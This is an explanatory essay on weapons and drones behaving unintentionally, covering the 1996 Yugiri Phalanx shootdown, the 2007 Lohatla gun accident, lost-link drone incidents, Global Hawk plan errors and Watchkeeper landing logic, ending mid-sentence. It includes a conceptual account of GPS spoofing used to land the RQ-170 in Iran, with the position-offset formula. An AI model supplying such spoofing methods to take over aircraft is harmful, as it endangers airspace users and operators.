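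In 1996 a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E Intruder that was towing a practice target during an exercise with the US Navy about 1,550 miles west of Hawaii. Sources disagree about the date only because of the time difference. The Seattle Times' *Japanese Navy Shoots Down U.S. Military Jet By Mistake* (1996) puts it at 10:15 p.m. on 3 June, Pacific time, when it was already 4 June in Japan. Both airmen ejected, and the Yugiri's boat picked them up within minutes. The pilot needed surgery for cuts to his face.

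The exercise tested how fast the ship could respond. The crew were meant to identify the aircraft, find the target it was towing and fire on the target with live ammunition. *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* (Newdick, 2021) gives the fullest account. It reports that American officials put the length of the tow cable at about two and a half miles, while a Japanese official put it at 100 metres.

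The likely cause depends on which distance is correct. At the aircraft's speed of 340 knots, a target 100 metres back would follow about half a second behind it, and the two radar echoes would be so close together that a gun could easily have locked on to the wrong one. A target two and a half miles back would follow more than 20 seconds behind, so the gun's crew would only have had to wait for the aircraft to pass. The American figure is easier to believe, since few aircrews would agree to live fire 100 metres behind them.

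The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported that Japanese officials first suggested a mechanical problem had caused the shootdown. Japan's Defense Agency withdrew that explanation in October. The agency's investigators blamed the gunnery officer and the captain, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The gunnery officer had given the order to fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position.

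The Yugiri's Phalanx therefore fired because someone ordered it to without knowing where the aircraft was. The gun then attacked the aircraft, which met its criteria at least as well as the target did. There was ample time to prevent the accident before the order but almost none afterwards, because the gun was firing 50 rounds a second. Newdick notes that later versions of Phalanx have cameras aligned with the gun, so an operator can see what it is about to shoot.

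### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 at the army's training centre at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The dead were five men and four women, aged between 20 and 30, all from one air-defence regiment. The gun was a Mark V, a version of the Swiss-designed twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon. According to Engineering News' *SA air defence artillery to be upgraded by German group*, South Africa reportedly bought 169 Oerlikons in 1963 and upgraded 48 to the Mark V standard in 1990.

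The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave parliament the first official account four days later, in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). Eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, all facing the same way and firing at ground targets. The crews had set them to "manual", so they aimed each gun and then clamped the barrels in position. In the alternative, "electric" mode, the barrels can move within limits set in a computer. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others went on firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung fully to the left, along the row, and one barrel fired a burst.

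An earlier newspaper report, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), was more dramatic. It described a gun that sprayed shells in every direction while an officer tried to shut it down, and blamed a "computer gremlin". Even the later, more sober accounts differ on basic facts. They include the Mail & Guardian's report of Lekota's speech, *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), and Engelbrecht's article on the outcome of the inquiry, *Software acquitted* (2008).

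| Account | Shells fired | Length of burst | Movement of the gun | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosken and colleagues, 13 October | Hundreds | Until the magazines were empty | Full circle | 11 |
| Lekota, 16 October | 15 to 20 | Under a second | Completely to the left | 15 |
| Mail & Guardian, 16 October | 15 to 20 | One-eighth of a second | Completely to the left | 15 |
| Engelbrecht, 25 January | 8 | Two seconds | 90 degrees to the left | 15 |

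No row after the first can be quite right. One barrel fires about 550 rounds a minute, or nine a second, so it would take about two seconds to fire 15 to 20 shells and just under one second to fire eight. In an eighth of a second it could fire only one. The shell counts and times may have been mixed up in retelling, because "15 to 20 in two seconds" and "eight in under a second" are both possible.

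The first-day story of a gun spinning in circles is much further from the truth. The minister told parliament that all the casualties had been hit from the right, which fits a single burst along the row. With either possible timing, nobody could have stopped the burst once it began.

One source of the computer-fault theory was Richard Young, an engineer who ran a defence electronics company. He told ITWeb that he could not believe the fault was purely mechanical. His company had worked on two upgrade programmes for South African air-defence guns in the mid-1990s. He said that during firing trials he had seen a gun go out of control several times and knock down a makeshift barrier of steel poles and rope. He had also heard that Oerlikon had warned that the gun was not designed for fully automatic control. South Africa had automated it anyway, and had done so without Oerlikon's help because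 the country was under an arms embargo.

The technology site Engadget brought this to a wider audience in *Software glitch investigated as possible cause of deadly robot cannon incident* (2007), which said the gun had been operating fully automatically. Lekota's account contradicts that. A day later, Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) quoted Jim O'Halloran of the defence publisher Jane's, who thought a jammed shell had exploded and set off other ammunition, spinning the turret. He called it "a very tragic accident, but it is not a robot gone out of control". He was probably right that no robot had gone out of control, but the inquiry found a different mechanical cause.

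A board of inquiry led by a retired major general, Johan Jooste, reported in January 2008. According to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, it found that a connection had broken between the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun from side to side, and a lever marked as the selector for the "hand-motor actuator". The name suggests that the lever lets the crew choose between turning the gun by hand and by motor. If so, the break could have left the motor driving the gun while the lever was set to manual, although the published findings do not state this explicitly.

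The board's most telling evidence was that ten of the army's 48 guns had sheared pins. A similar pin had failed on a gun in another country, and Lekota said the manufacturer had not told South Africa about it or explained how to correct or prevent such failures. The board wanted the guns redesigned and wanted the army to retest them before accepting them back. The police inquiry also found a mechanical failure, and both inquiries ruled out negligence and a software fault.

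The finding deserves more weight than Young's theory because it rests on a broken part and an inspection of the whole fleet. It also fits the manual setting, in which the computer was not aiming the guns. It is compatible with Young's observation too, because a gun with a sheared pin in the 1990s might have gone out of control in the same way. But the public has had to take the finding largely on trust, and it leaves several questions open.

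The broken connection explains why the gun turned but not why it fired. Lekota's wording implies that the crew were already shooting when it swung. In that case only the turn was uncommanded, and the crew had meant to fire, but in another direction. If they were not shooting, there must have been a second fault that no official has described.

It is also unclear why nothing held the gun in place, since the barrel was supposed to be clamped. Young said after the inquiry that his information suggested the end-stops were missing. End-stops keep a gun from turning outside a chosen arc, and he said they would also have cut its electrical and hydraulic power. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition member of parliament, asked a similar question about the gun's fixed safety pins in Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*. If the stops were missing, the finding of no negligence is hard to accept, because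 somebody should have fitted them. Officials also did not say whether the repair moments earlier was related to the failure.

Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007) reported that the soldiers' union argued the police finding confirmed its concerns about the age and maintenance of the guns. The ten sheared pins are consistent with that, but also with a weak design or a maker who failed to pass on a warning. Who was responsible depends on why the pins sheared. Lekota said in January 2008 that the government had not decided whether to act against the manufacturer, which he did not name.

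The full report could settle some of this. Lekota had promised parliament that the results would be public, but Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) quoted his spokesman as saying the full report was unlikely to be released. Lindiwe Sisulu, the second minister to follow Lekota, later confirmed that it was complete. She told parliament that because the matter was sensitive, the head of the armed forces would brief her in person if she asked. The police had meanwhile sent their file to the public prosecutor, and Engelbrecht expected a public inquest to follow, but later coverage cites no verdict.

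On the available evidence, the gun at Lohatla acted without a command because of a mechanical break. Nobody had set it to choose its own targets, so the accident is a poor example of a robot turning on its makers. The layout of the range also contributed greatly to the number of deaths. The army had lined up the guns 20 metres apart for instruction, so when the gun at the right-hand end swung left, it pointed at seven other crews.

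## Drones that lost their control link

Unlike the gun crews at Lohatla, who stood beside their weapons, a drone's crew may be thousands of miles from the aircraft. A radio or satellite link carries the crew's commands to the drone and sends back what they see. If the link fails, the drone is supposed to fly on under instructions already stored in its computer.

### From the missed signal to the empty tank

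The control link consists of an uplink, which carries commands to the drone, and a downlink, or return link, which brings back video, position and engine readings. Crews fly the US Air Force's Predators and Reapers by direct radio near the airfield and by satellite farther away. Losing either the uplink or the downlink ends normal control, because a crew that can send commands but receives nothing cannot see what the commands do.

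Short interruptions to the control link are routine, for example when a drone banks and its own wing blocks the aerial. The usual design therefore includes a timer that restarts with each valid signal, and the computer treats the link as lost only when the timer runs out. If the timer is set very short, the drone will break off its mission at every interruption, but if it is set to 30 seconds, a drone flying at 200 miles an hour will cover more than a mile and a half before it reacts.

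A drone that loses its link on a runway has no time to wait for it to return. In one Reaper accident that the U.S. Air Force investigated, the uplink failed three seconds after touchdown. The crew heard a loud beep and saw a red warning, and a stored routine called "high speed lost link logic" took over the engine setting. The accident cost $21.5 million.

A drone that loses its control link in flight normally follows a route the pilot entered in advance. The pilot needs to keep this route up to date, since a direct route home that was clear at take-off may later cross a mountain or a border. The drone may circle until the link returns, or fly back to within radio range of its base so that a crew there can land it. Its transponder can alert air traffic controllers by sending a code for lost communications. Meanwhile, the crew work through a checklist, try another control station and ask radar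 operators to look for the aircraft.

If nobody restores the link, the flight ends when the fuel runs out or someone destroys the drone. A Reaper returning from a combat mission on 6 May 2017 lost its downlink on the final approach to land. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Released* attributes the lost downlink to a second Reaper on the ground, whose transmitter was on high power and drowned out the signal. The crew could not recover the link, and the first Reaper flew until it ran out of fuel.

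A stored lost-link procedure also works only if the aircraft can still fly it. In June 2015 a fuel leak caught fire in a Predator's engine compartment. The fire damaged the data link, the electrical system and the flight controls, and the engine then failed completely. U.S. Air Force investigators found that this damage prevented the Predator from flying its lost-link route.

### The Hellcat over Los Angeles County, 1956

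In the 1950s the US Navy used old Grumman Hellcat fighters as radio-controlled targets. One took off from Point Mugu, on the California coast, at 11:34 a.m. on 16 August 1956 for a missile test over the Pacific. According to The X-Hunters' *The Battle of Palmdale*, it did not respond when controllers tried to steer it towards the target area. Instead, it made a climbing turn to the south-east, towards Los Angeles.

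The Air Force sent two F-89D Scorpion interceptors from a base five miles away. They had no guns but carried 208 unguided rockets between them, in pods of 52. According to War History Online, they attacked three times. The first aircraft fired 42 rockets near Castaic and missed, and the second also missed. They fired another 32 each near Newhall, and in the third attack they fired the rest. None of the rockets hit the Hellcat, which eventually ran out of fuel and crashed in the desert near Palmdale.

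The rockets fired at the drone landed in an inhabited area and probably endangered more people than the drone did. The next day's Los Angeles Times, as quoted by Cougar News, reported that people in the north of the county "found themselves under rocket bombardment".

The Hellcat had nothing on board that could choose the city as a destination, but an aircraft with nobody steering it will turn if a control surface sits slightly off centre. A writer on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog, who had worked on many target-drone flights, joked that every such drone contains a secret "city seeker" that comes to life at random. Nobody commanded the Hellcat's turn, and there is no sign that it had a stored procedure to follow if it lost its control link.

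### The armed Reaper over Afghanistan, 2009

The Reaper that an F-15E fighter attacked on 13 September 2009 did have such a procedure. U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009), a statement issued the same day, reports that the crew lost "positive control" during a combat mission. When the drone stayed on a course that would take it out of Afghan airspace, a crewed aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring it down. The Reaper hit a mountainside in northern Afghanistan, injuring nobody.

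Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* describes this as the first time a pilot had to shoot down an errant drone. The Scorpion crews of 1956 had tried to shoot one down but missed. An Air Force spokesman told the magazine that commanders gave the order only after they had tried every way of regaining control.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) describes a different ending, summarising a New York Times report based on Pentagon documents published by WikiLeaks. In this account, the fighter's Sidewinder missile knocked out the Reaper's engine. The controller then regained the link at the last minute and deliberately steered the drone into a remote mountainside before it could reach Tajikistan.

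This is probably what happened. The story comes from one set of documents and one newspaper's reading of them, but the military did not write those documents for the public and had little reason to invent such a detail. The Air Force's statement does not mention a regained link, but it does not rule one out. The Air Force released it within hours, before any board had investigated.

Nobody has explained why the link came back. A missile hit is unlikely to fix a radio fault, so the link might have returned anyway. Commanders could not have known that, and the drone was nearing the Afghan border.

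It is also unclear why the Reaper did not follow its lost-link route. The computer may never have detected the loss of the link, the stored route may have been wrong, or the fault may have been in the flight controls rather than the link. "Positive control" is vague enough to cover all of these. The drone was armed, but it released no weapon, and there is no evidence that it selected a target or a destination. People decided to fire the missile and, if the leaked account is right, also chose where the drone would crash.

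### The Fire Scout near Washington, 2010

The Navy published more about an incident of its own in 2010. On 2 August, an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing about 3,000 pounds, was making a test flight from the naval air station at Patuxent River, Maryland. Its operators lost contact with it about 75 minutes after take-off, according to FlightGlobal (2010). The Fire Scout should then have returned to base, but it flew north-west into the restricted airspace around Washington. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reported that it was about 40 miles from the city.

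A Navy officer quoted in The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) said the unmanned helicopter flew 23 miles before the operators switched to another control station, restored the link and landed it at a nearby field. Although the most important part of its lost-link response failed, its transponder correctly signalled that it had lost communications, and the Navy stayed in touch with civil air traffic controllers throughout.

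The Navy blamed a "software anomaly". As The Register reconstructs it, a command from the ground apparently reached the helicopter just as the lost-link routine was about to begin. The software then abandoned the routine, perhaps because receiving a command counted as proof that the crew were back in control. They were not, and the helicopter flew on.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two events comes first. Such errors are hard to find in testing. If the command had come a few seconds earlier or later, the procedure would probably have worked. By that summer the Navy had flown Fire Scouts for more than 1,000 hours, quite possibly without the two events ever coinciding.

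The Navy restricted flights until it had modified the software. The loss of the link was a fault. The Fire Scout then followed its software, rather than rebelling as The Register's headline suggested, but the programmers had not foreseen that combination of events, so the command had an unintended result.

### Two disappearances in 2017

On 31 January 2017 soldiers at Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona launched a Shadow, a 450-pound surveillance drone, from a catapult and lost contact with it almost at once. They searched nearby and found nothing, and the Army concluded that the drone had probably broken up in the area. Nine days later a hiker found it in a tree in the mountains west of Denver, with a wing missing.

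Stars and Stripes pieced together most of the flight from Civil Air Patrol radar data. The Shadow flew east into New Mexico, then turned sharply north and stayed above about 12,000 feet, high enough to clear the mountains. Radar lost it near the Colorado border after it had flown about 400 miles in five hours and ten minutes. The crash site was another 232 miles away.

The Shadow's 77-mile range is the reach of its ground station's radio. Much of the puzzlement at the time was about how a drone with that range could have travelled more than 600 miles, but the aircraft can stay up for about nine hours. It averaged 77 miles an hour while it was on radar (the match with the radio range is a coincidence). At that speed, the last 232 miles would have taken three hours, for a total of a little over eight. The drone probably flew until it had used most or all of its fuel.

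The drone's software could send it back to its launch point after a lost link, but this did not happen. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had worked on unmanned systems policy, thought the emergency programming might have failed and that the Shadow "just kept flying" in the direction it was last pointing. That explains the long northward leg better than the right-angled turn before it. A leftover waypoint or a procedure that ran only in part could account for the turn, but the Army declined to give details during its investigation.

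Scharre remarked that a soldier who got lost at Fort Huachuca would not keep walking to Colorado. A soldier would notice that something was wrong, but the Shadow apparently had no rule for stopping after a certain time or distance from base. Designers could add one, such as shutting off the engine over empty country after a set time, but it would cause accidents of its own if it ran at the wrong moment.

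The second aircraft, a Predator, has never been found. On 4 September 2017 it was 16 hours into a mission over the Middle East or a neighbouring region (the Air Force has not named the country) and flying normally at 13,000 feet. A new crew took over in Nevada and within a minute lost both the video feed and the command link. They started the emergency checklist and asked radar controllers and a nearby fighter to search the drone's last known position and its preset emergency route. None of them could confirm where it was.

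The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* rules out the weather, the crew, the maintenance and the cockpit as causes. Engineers examined the data logs and found no malfunction before the link failed. The Air Force appointed the board in July 2018, ten months after the loss. The board's president found that the aircraft was lost because the link failed and, "for unknown reasons", could not be restored.

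This describes what happened but does not explain why. If the Predator had carried out its stored procedure, someone should have had a fair chance of seeing it along the route. The searchers may have missed it, or whatever broke the link may also have disabled the aircraft, as the engine fire did in 2015. Hostile fire would leave the same gap in the data, although the report does not suggest it. A new crew had taken over a minute before the link was lost, but the investigators checked the cockpit and cleared both members.

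An earlier Predator disappeared in much the same way in May 2009, during the war in Afghanistan, after it lost its return link. Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009) records that the president of the investigation board "could not determine the cause". He was able to rule out nearly the same possible causes as the president of the later board did in 2018. Only the later loss has an official cause, probably because the Air Force had lowered its standard of proof by then.

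### When an enemy interferes

None of the failures described so far required enemy action, but armed forces also break control links deliberately and attack the satellite navigation on which most stored routes depend. The Independent's *Europe's risk from Ukrainian drones* (2026) identifies the two main methods as jamming, which overwhelms a receiver with a strong signal on the same frequency, and spoofing, which imitates the real signal so that the receiver calculates a false position. Both are possible because navigation satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away and their signals are faint when they reach the ground.

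The consequences for a drone depend on which signal the enemy attacks:

| Interference | Immediate effect | What the drone then does |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming the control link | Crew lose video, command or both | Starts its lost-link procedure |
| Jamming satellite navigation | Computer loses its measured position | Estimates its position from speed and heading, with a growing error |
| Spoofing satellite navigation | Computer accepts a false position | Follows its route or procedure normally, but in the wrong place |

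### The RQ-170 in Iran, 2011

In early December 2011 Iran obtained an RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American stealth drone that the CIA had been flying from Afghanistan. Iranian officials first said they had shot it down, according to Silicon UK, but the aircraft they showed on television was nearly whole. The American side said its operators had "lost control" and blamed a malfunction.

An Iranian engineer working on the captured drone gave a much more detailed account in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said that Iranian specialists first jammed the control link, which put the drone on autopilot, and then fed it false GPS signals, so that it landed in Iran while its computer calculated that it was at its base in Afghanistan. By his account, they did not need to break the link's encryption because they never sent the drone any commands.

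The geometry is simple. Suppose the false signals add an error *e* to the drone's true position. The autopilot steers until the reported position matches the stored position of the base, *h*, at which point the drone is really at *h* − *e*. To bring it down at a chosen place *p*, the attacker must create an error of

*e* = *h* − *p*.

The attacker therefore needs to know where the drone's home is, and has to get the false position right in height as well as on the map. The engineer said the landing site was within a few metres of the base's altitude, but that the difference damaged the drone's underside. This would explain why Iran covered the undercarriage with banners when it displayed the drone.

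Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had already described in 2003 how an attacker could first transmit a target's true position and then gradually shift it. A former US Navy specialist in electronic warfare told the Monitor that redirecting a drone in this way was "certainly possible", though not easy. Military GPS receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to forge, so Iran would have had to get around those, perhaps by jamming them so that the drone would switch to civilian signals.

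American officials rejected the story, and one told Fox News it was "ludicrous". Goldsmith (2011), in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*, also doubted it. The engineer was anonymous, and Iran had good reason to advertise its skill. Iran had also claimed earlier that it shot the drone down, which weakens his credibility.

The security writer Bruce Schneier found neither side convincing. In *Iranians Capture U.S. Drone*, Schneier (2011) observed that the drone had evidently not crashed, that its fail-safes seemed to have failed, and that a simple malfunction made little sense. He also thought it would be a serious design failure if Iran could take over the control channel. The engineer's version, which appeared later, avoids both difficulties because the control channel stays secure and the fail-safe works. The drone flies home, but it navigates using a false position.

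But an intact drone is weaker evidence for a hijacking than it seems. The Shadow flew for hours without control and came down in a tree mostly intact. A stealth drone that ran out of fuel and glided onto flat desert might also have ended up with only a damaged belly and a dented wing. Iran may well have done what the engineer described, but nobody has published evidence that would settle the question.

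In the engineer's account, the drone followed a command that had an unintended result, because an enemy exploited a rule that the drone's owners had written to save it. In the American account, the drone acted without a command, though it did not choose to land in Iran in either account.

### Uran-9 and Okhotnik

Russia's Uran-9 is a ground vehicle the size of a small tank, armed with a 30 mm cannon and machine guns and designed to be remotely controlled from up to three kilometres away. Russia tested it in Syria, and in April 2018 A. P. Anisimov, an officer of a defence ministry research institute, described the results at a conference in St Petersburg. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* reported his findings.

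Anisimov listed 17 losses of control that lasted up to a minute and two that lasted up to an hour and a half. Among low-rise buildings, the vehicle's average working range was 300 to 500 metres. Bendett (2018) notes in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* that this was up to nine-tenths less than the intended range.

Jamming may have contributed, since many forces were operating in Syria, but nobody has produced evidence of it. The buildings are enough to explain the lost link, because walls block and reflect radio signals. The National Interest's *Russia's Uran-9 Unmanned Ground Vehicle Is in Trouble* says it is unclear what "loss of control" meant but infers that the vehicle stopped. That is the most likely reading, because no account describes the vehicle driving off or firing by itself, and a ground vehicle, unlike an aircraft, can stand still until the link returns.

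Anisimov wanted secure communications and navigation that would work without satellites, and he considered the vehicle's low autonomy one of its problems. Making the vehicle more autonomous would involve a trade-off for designers, because a machine that depends less on its link is harder for an enemy to disable but gives its operators less opportunity to correct it.

The Okhotnik is a Russian stealth drone of more than 20 tonnes, designed to fly alongside the Su-57 fighter. On 5 October 2024 video appeared online of one aircraft shooting down another near Kostyantynivka in eastern Ukraine, and the wreckage turned out to be an Okhotnik. BBC News' *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* reports that the attacker was apparently an Su-57. Analysts told the BBC that the Russians had most likely lost control of the drone, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming, and destroyed it to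 keep Ukraine from capturing it. Neither government commented officially.

Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, a report for Janes, cautions that the video does not establish the type of fighter. Unnamed Russian officials had told local media that the drone malfunctioned on a test flight and that its escort shot it down for safety. The wreck contained what looked like part of a glide bomb, which suggests a combat mission. Both accounts could be true, since Russia may have been testing the drone in combat, but safety is a weak explanation for shooting down a 20-tonne aircraft over a populated district. A more plausible reason is to keep the drone out of enemy hands, though this only partly worked because the debris fell where Ukrainian investigators could reach it.

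As with the Reaper in 2009, a fighter pilot had to stop the drone because its lost-link procedure had not. Nobody outside Russia knows what that procedure was, whether it started or whether jamming disrupted it. A drone that held its course near the front line would soon have crossed it, so the incident can be explained without any decision by the drone.

### Stray attack drones in the Baltic states

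The best-documented recent cases come from Ukraine's long-range drone attacks on Russian ports and refineries near the Baltic Sea. The drones navigate to stored coordinates and can fly much of the way without a control link, so Russian jammers mainly disrupt their navigation.

Early on 24 August 2025, a drone exploded in a field in Estonia, about 50 miles from the Russian border. The War Zone's *Stray Drone Striking Estonia Highlights Dangers Of Rapidly Expanding Long-Range War* (2025) reports that it was apparently the first Ukrainian drone to enter a neutral or allied country since one reached Croatia in March 2022. Ukraine had attacked the port of Ust-Luga that day. The head of Estonia's security service thought Russian jamming had diverted the drone from targets inside Russia.

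*The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, describes three more incidents in March 2026. On 23 March, a drone that Lithuanian radar had failed to detect crashed in southern Lithuania. Two more crashed on 25 March, and one of them hit the chimney of a power station at Auvere in Estonia without interrupting the electricity supply. Russian drones had also strayed, including one that crashed in Latvia in September 2024, probably on its way to Ukraine.

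By November the alerts were affecting large cities. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four drones entered Baltic airspace in one night. One warning covered Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 people. Nobody was hurt. In May the Latvian prime minister had dismissed her defence minister over gaps in air defence, and she then had to resign herself.

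Governments disagree about whether Russia only jams the drones or deliberately steers them into NATO countries. Reuters' *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian foreign ministry spokesman as saying Kyiv had intelligence that the redirection was deliberate. Lithuania's foreign minister also called it deliberate, while an adviser to the country's president said only that it was possible.

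Ordinary jamming could explain many of the incidents. A drone that loses satellite navigation has to rely on its own estimate of its heading. After 300 miles, a steady four-degree error would put it 21 miles off course, and Ust-Luga is only about 20 miles from Estonia. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, also notes that Ukraine has sent hundreds of drones towards north-western Russia and that relatively few have strayed. That looks more like occasional drift than a reliable method of steering. Deliberate spoofing is still possible in particular cases, especially where a drone ended up far from any plausible route, but Ukraine has not published its intelligence.

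Ukraine's choice of routes also matters, because people set the route before launch and one near the border leaves less room for navigation errors. A senior Swedish military source told Reuters that Ukraine deliberately flew drones close to the Baltic border because Russia would hesitate to fire towards NATO territory. Ukraine denied this and said it chose routes that minimised the danger to its allies. Estonia's defence minister asked Ukraine to keep its drones as far from NATO territory as possible.

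When Russia spoofed these drones, they carried out their commands from a false position; when it only jammed them, they followed their instruments' best estimate, or drifted once that had failed. They did not select the countries they entered or the objects they hit. The danger comes from the explosives aboard, since a surveillance drone that struck a power-station chimney would be little more than a nuisance.

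Countries that these drones fly over also have to identify them. On 19 May 2026 Romanian F-16s on a NATO patrol shot down a drone over Estonia with a single missile. The pilots identified it by sight before they fired, despite heavy Russian jamming (Estonian Defence Forces, *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace*, 2026). Ukraine apologised. That drone arrived at noon, and identifying one by sight is harder at night. Early on 27 November Latvia detected a drone near its eastern border, and NATO sent up fighters. Latvia also launched an interceptor drone, but it returned to its launch site without establishing where the intruder had come from (Cole, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*, 2026).

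## Vehicles that carried out faulty plans or software logic

On 29 March 1999, one of the US Air Force's new Global Hawks was flying normally when its flight termination system sent it into a dive, because people at another base were testing the system's code. The system puts the aircraft into a dive when an onboard receiver picks up a coded radio command. The pilotless Hellcat that flew over Los Angeles County in 1956 had shown why test ranges need a way to bring a drone down.

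In accidents like this one, the control system works but carries out an instruction that is wrong for the situation. They can happen without a lost link or a broken part.

### Two Global Hawks in 1999

The Global Hawk is a surveillance drone with a 116-foot wingspan that can stay airborne for more than a day and cruise at about 60,000 feet. It follows a flight plan loaded before take-off. *Innovative Development*, a study of the programme by the research organisation RAND, cites an operator who said the designers had expected people to use it like a "wind-up toy".

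The drone had left Edwards Air Force Base in California and was crossing the neighbouring range at China Lake, according to NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system* (1999). Officials at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada did not know it was there when they transmitted the flight termination code. Time's *The Pentagon Capers* reports that the drone rolled onto its back at 400 miles an hour and dived into the desert, surprising the pilot of the F-16 following it. In the same sequence, it shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its flaps for a spiral. The Air Force put the loss at $45 million, and the programme lost its only complete set of sensors.

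Accounts differ on what Nellis was testing. Soon after the crash, the journalist Guy Norris reported that the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, blamed an abort signal from a test of another remotely operated vehicle. According to RAND's later study, Nellis was preparing for the Global Hawk's own first exercise. RAND's account is more plausible because it draws on the accident board's findings and would explain why the drone accepted the code.

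The drone's height made the mistake possible. Such signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits their reach. Over flat ground, a receiver *h* metres up can pick up a transmitter on the surface from about

*d* = 4.1√*h* kilometres away.

Norris gives the distance as more than 250 kilometres. At that distance, an aircraft below about 3,700 metres (12,000 feet) would have been beyond the horizon. From 60,000 feet, the horizon is about 550 kilometres away.

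According to FlightGlobal, the rules required users to coordinate frequencies only within a single training area, and Edwards and Nellis were in different ones. The Air Force changed its procedures after the crash.

There may also have been an administrative mistake. The contractor, Ryan Aeronautical, had aborted the flight on a Friday and was repeating it the following Monday. According to the accident report, Ryan did not follow the notification procedures for the revised mission. Some participants told RAND that Ryan had informed the right office at Edwards, but that the person who normally coordinated frequencies was on leave that day.

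RAND observes that nobody on the aircraft or on the ground could disregard the command. That is hard to avoid in a termination system, which has to work even when the flight computer has failed or the crew have lost control. If either could veto the command, the system might fail when people most needed it. It would be safer to make the command harder to send by mistake, for example by giving each aircraft a different code for each flight.

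The people who send the command can also check where the aircraft will fall. In December 2025 a navigation fault took a drone outside its permitted area during a test over Salisbury Plain in England. According to the accident report *Experimental Drone Variant 4J*, the flight ended only after confirmation that the drone was over safe ground.

A stray signal caused the Global Hawk's dive, which its crew had not ordered. In the accident that followed on 6 December 1999, the drone carried out a command in its own mission plan, with an unintended result.

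A Global Hawk drone returned early from a flight because of a temperature problem in its electronics bay. The early return put it into a contingency mode, and heavy air traffic at Edwards Air Force Base then forced it to use a secondary contingency plan for landing and taxiing. It landed normally and came to a full stop. Then it accelerated, turned right and ran off the runway, and its nose gear collapsed. Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* reported that the drone had received a command to taxi at 155 knots, or nearly 180 miles an hour.

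According to RAND, the plan contained commands for the drone to speed up and turn right as it would after take-off. The plan apparently had flight instructions where taxi instructions belonged, though the published accounts do not explain how they got there. Nobody had validated the taxi commands for that contingency, and the drone evidently had no rule that rejected an absurd taxi speed. Liang (2000), in *Air Force*, called the cause a "software glitch", which is misleading if taken to mean that the flight software malfunctioned, because the software did what the plan specified.

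The planning process made such an error likely. Preparing one flight took weeks or months, and the Air Force's planning software could not easily handle long missions with hundreds of waypoints. If a route had 200 waypoints and two backup plans for each, planners would have to check 400 backup plans, none of which would be used on a flight that went well. Staff at Edwards were working on five or more missions at a time.

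The contractors had known since they bid that the planning system would need much more money, but the programme put off the investment. The Air Force test squadron said afterwards that it had expected planning to break down. Flight tests stopped until March 2000, the programme changed how it validated plans, and the Air Force's test centre took over responsibility for testing.

Another Global Hawk crashed in June 2017 because its computer acted on false sensor data. According to Air Force Times' *Faulty nav data caused drone to enter fatal dive, break apart* (2018), the crew switched off two of the drone's four navigators after take-off, which was standard procedure. Less than an hour later, one of the remaining two began to produce bad data. The drone did not detect the fault. It rolled almost upside down, dived and broke apart over California. Switching off two navigators may have removed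 the best chance of catching the error, because a computer needs at least three instruments to tell by comparison which one is wrong.

### How a Watchkeeper registers that it has landed

The Watchkeeper is a half-tonne surveillance drone that the British Army bought from the manufacturer Thales. Its crew send commands from a ground station, and a computer on the drone flies and lands it. The crew cannot move the flight controls directly.

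That computer needs to register the moment of landing. On the runway, tilting the tail surfaces to push the nose down presses the front wheel onto the surface so that the drone can steer, but the same movement in the air starts a dive.

The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) gives the fullest public account of the landing software. An earlier drone, the Hermes 450, had a switch on its main landing gear that detected contact with the ground. Some of these switches had failed, and the Army wanted the Watchkeeper to use rough airstrips that might damage them, so Thales replaced the switch with a calculation. The Watchkeeper has a nose-gear switch that keeps the laser and radar from operating on the ground, but the landing computer does not use it.

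In a normal landing, the calculation works like this:

1. When the laser altimeters under the fuselage read less than one metre, the computer opens a brief "ground touch" window.
2. During the window, it looks for the jolt of the main wheels hitting the runway and the drop of the nose that follows.
3. It checks whether the drone has bounced. Once any bounce is over, it changes the drone's status to "on ground".
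4. It then moves the tail surfaces to push the nose down.

If the drone has not completed the sequence within 2.8 seconds, the computer aborts the landing and the drone climbs away for another attempt.

The second step uses a simple formula. Let *a* be a measure of vertical acceleration in metres per second squared, and *q* the rate at which the nose is rising, in degrees per second. The computer registers a touchdown if

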